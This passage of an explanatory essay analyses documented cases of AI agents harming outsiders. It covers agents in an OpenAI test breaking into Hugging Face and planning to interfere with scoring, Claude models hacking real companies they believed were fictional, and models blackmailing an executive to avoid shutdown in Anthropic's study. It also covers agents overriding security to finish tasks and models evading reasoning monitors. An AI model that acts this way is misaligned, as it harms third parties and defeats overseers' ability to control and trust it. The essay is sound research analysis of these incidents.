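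By the same analysis, the main motive was understanding the scoring program for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. In a technical report published the same month, OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions. The kind of harm is the same either way, because the agents wanted something they thought the company had. The third row is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, since login details are useful for almost any task.

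OpenAI calls the agents' actions a "byproduct" of trying to solve the test. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, but the agents broke in on purpose. Without Hugging Face, they would have had one fewer possible source of information, and they couldn't have read its private data without breaking in. The break-in is therefore closer to hunting deer than to ploughing up nests by the two tests used for the farmer, even though the agents bore the company no ill will.

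The company's staff also had to trace the intruders and replace stolen login details, and none of that work helped the agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The plan required the loss of privacy but not the cleanup, so whether the attack was predation depends on which harm is meant. The transcripts can't settle which to count, because they record what happened, and the problem of closeness is about how to describe an act.

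The harm in an earlier episode was more clearly a by-product. Agents taking the same test in June had been exchanging messages through a service inside OpenAI's network that supplied them with software. They used it so heavily that it went down on 4 July. The agents gained nothing from the outage, which led OpenAI to investigate and replace the service, and the replacement wiped their messages. People could have prevented the outage, since a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

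Some of the agents were not completely indifferent to the harm. METR found that they often recognised the attack as outside their task, and a few asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

There were exceptions. One agent refused to take part. Another could have deleted or restarted some of Hugging Face's machines and held back on ethical grounds, though it kept using its stolen access. A third wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. Leaving the machines alone probably didn't hinder the agent, while giving up the email may have deprived the group of some data. A handful of such cases among hundreds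 of attackers is weak evidence of how agents would behave if restraint hindered them more.

### Attacks on targets that the agents took for fictional

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. In each run, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a secret. Anthropic had told it that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that provided the test environment.

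In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took login details and got into a database that held several hundred rows of the company's data. The secret was never there, so the model would have lost nothing if the company had not existed, but it broke in because it thought the secret might be there. A burglar who breaks into the wrong house is still a burglar, so it makes sense to apply the tests to the plan as the agent understood it. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but never stopped for that reason.

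A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, published booby-trapped software on a public website, expecting the fictional company to install it. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had run it, including one belonging to a security company that the model didn't know existed. Up to that point, the harm to the security company was an unforeseen by-product. But the software sent back the company's login details, and the model chose to use them to get further into its systems.

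It is unclear how far Mythos 5 foresaw the harm. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. When automatic scanners began installing the software, it took them to be part of the simulation.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed what Anthropic told them. After a further review in September, it identified two recurring alignment problems, one of which was biased reasoning. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Mythos 5's recklessness concerned the company most. The wider search also found an earlier break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

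Biased reasoning makes it harder to tell foreseen from unforeseen harm. An agent that can finish its task only if no real person is at risk has a motive to conclude that no one is. A farmer who doesn't ask where his drain leads is in a similar position, and few people would accept his ignorance as an excuse.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The agents had internet access by design. According to OpenAI, their instructions identified the networks they could attack and named some systems that were off limits, but did not specify how they could use the open internet.

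The programmer Simon Willison was not surprised by the outcome, because the institute had not restricted the agents' network access and had switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. He describes how one agent offered someone a change to their software with an attack hidden in it, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed the change. This plan could work only if a person trusted the reviewer, so it is predation of the kind Quinn called opportunistic. It is a clearer example than the Hugging Face case, where the agents were trying to get data and did not need anyone's trust.

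### Blackmail as a way to remove an obstacle

Researchers have also set up situations in which a model can gain by harming someone. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model controls a fictional company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

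Without the executive, the model would not have faced his plan to shut it down, so blackmailing him was a way to remove an obstacle, though by threat rather than force. The models stopped blackmailing anyone when the researchers removed both the planned shutdown and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's.

The usual criticism is that the scenario was contrived. The researchers had closed off other ways for the model to achieve its goal, and they had placed the affair prominently among a small number of emails, so blackmail was the obvious next step. They acknowledged both problems. The lack of other options matters more for the opportunity-cost argument, because an experiment that offers no good alternative to harm can't show whether a model would have taken one.

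The study offers some evidence against another explanation, that the models were playing along with what they took to be a test. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Mythos 5, by contrast, attacked because it had decided that nothing was real. Perhaps models behave better when they suspect a test of their conduct, but see less reason to hold back when they suspect a test of their hacking skills.

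*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the study with case studies of four other failures: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. Case studies can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but not how often it occurs. Fraud is predation, but when a model assists a fraudster, the person using the model gets the money, so a model might still help even if it had excellent opportunities of its own.

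### Pursuing a task regardless of damage

In other experiments, the harm does not benefit the agent. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) gave agents 90 tasks on a desktop computer to test for what they call blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. Some tasks looked harmless until the agent considered the context. Others left out information, so the agent had to guess, or asked for something contradictory or impossible.

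Nine models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, showed the tendency about 81 per cent of the time on average. Shayegani and colleagues wrote the tasks to bring it out, so the figure does not estimate how often it occurs in everyday use. Adding warnings to the instructions reduced the tendency but did not remove it.

These agents resemble the builder in the wood more than the blackmailing models do. They had a job to finish and took too little account of the consequences. The match isn't exact, because in some of the tasks the user's request was itself harmful, so the harm was not a side effect.

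OpenAI found related behaviour when it reviewed its training records. One agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent took control of the computer it was working on to change it. The training system rewarded the agent for succeeding. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run for the model that later led the attack on Hugging Face.

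This is a real-world example of the incomplete objectives that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed. The score depended on the time shown on the post but not on the computer's security. The model took control deliberately, but any weakening of the computer's security was a by-product. OpenAI had trained the same model to be highly persistent because persistence is useful on hard problems. That training made the model better at finishing tasks but also more likely to go out of bounds to finish them.

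### Whether newer models do less harm

If the opportunity-cost argument applied directly to present systems, more capable models might be expected to do less deliberate harm. Tests of OpenAI's models have produced mixed evidence on this.

In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the victims were outside the scope of the exercise. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, so the figures do not describe the product customers use.

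Part of the gap between Sol and Astra may reflect skill. If both models attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, but Sol succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them, the results would be much the same as those observed. Astra would then do more harm than Sol without being more willing to do it, like the far more capable agent in Becker's model who steals because he is good at it.

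Other evidence favours Astra. OpenAI says its alignment tests show that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports that in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a login and used it to read people's messages. In another, it altered a script to get around a safeguard. Astra also searched for login details more often than Sol did.

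Both results could be right. In ordinary office work, a more capable model can usually finish the job honestly, so it has less reason to break rules. In a hacking exercise, breaking the rules may help, and a more capable model is more likely to get away with it. That would explain why Astra did better than Sol in one test and worse in the other, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. The company also found that models like Astra could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning when testers told them to. If models began to do this without instructions, investigators would find it much harder to tell deliberate harm from accidental harm.

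Anthropic's models don't show a clear trend toward better behaviour in newer models either. The third break-in it disclosed in July involved an internal research model, the newest of the three. After scanning about 9,000 targets and getting into one company's application, it determined that the company had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped. Opus 4.7, the oldest, had carried on. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Mythos 5, though also newer than Opus 4.7, took most of the unauthorised actions in the UK institute's incident.

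The instructions and software an agent runs with may affect its behaviour more than which generation of model it uses. OpenAI tested how often a model tries to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Astra and Sol differed less than fivefold in the UK institute's simulation. The two tests measured different things, and OpenAI's was preliminary, but developers can evidently change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its capabilities.

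Astra's rate of serious flags in the office simulation was a little under half of Sol's, so Astra would still cause a greater number of serious incidents than Sol if people gave it three times as many tasks.

### Agents with no earnings of their own

The behavior of these agents is only weak evidence for or against the opportunity-cost argument, because they had no wages to lose, no property to protect and no plans for after the test. The closest thing they had to lawful earnings was the score they could get by doing the task as intended.

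For some ExploitGym tasks, that was zero, because the weakness an agent was supposed to use could not lead it to the secret text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent of them. Yet these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

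Agents that could succeed honestly seem mostly to have stayed away from the group that planned the attack, which fits the opportunity-cost argument well. But agents with hard tasks also tended to work longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to join the message board. A better test would give every agent the same amount of time and vary only whether its task was possible.

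The agents did weigh some risks. Some experiments on the scoring system were likely to ruin the chances of the agent that ran them, so the organisers recruited agents that had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their chances. One agent abandoned a plan to interfere with the scoring because it expected the plan to help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and put the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20 per cent. Others went ahead and sacrificed their chances to help the group, which a purely self-interested thief would not do. In all these decisions, harm to its own score was what might have held an agent back, and that calculation would not include an outside company's losses.

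The agents also misjudged their alternatives. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the secret text for any of their tasks. They didn't rely on this because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. That would still have been cheating, but it would not have harmed Hugging Face. The opportunity-cost argument assumes that an agent knows how good its harmless options are. If OpenAI had told these agents how it would score them, most of them might have had no reason to attack.
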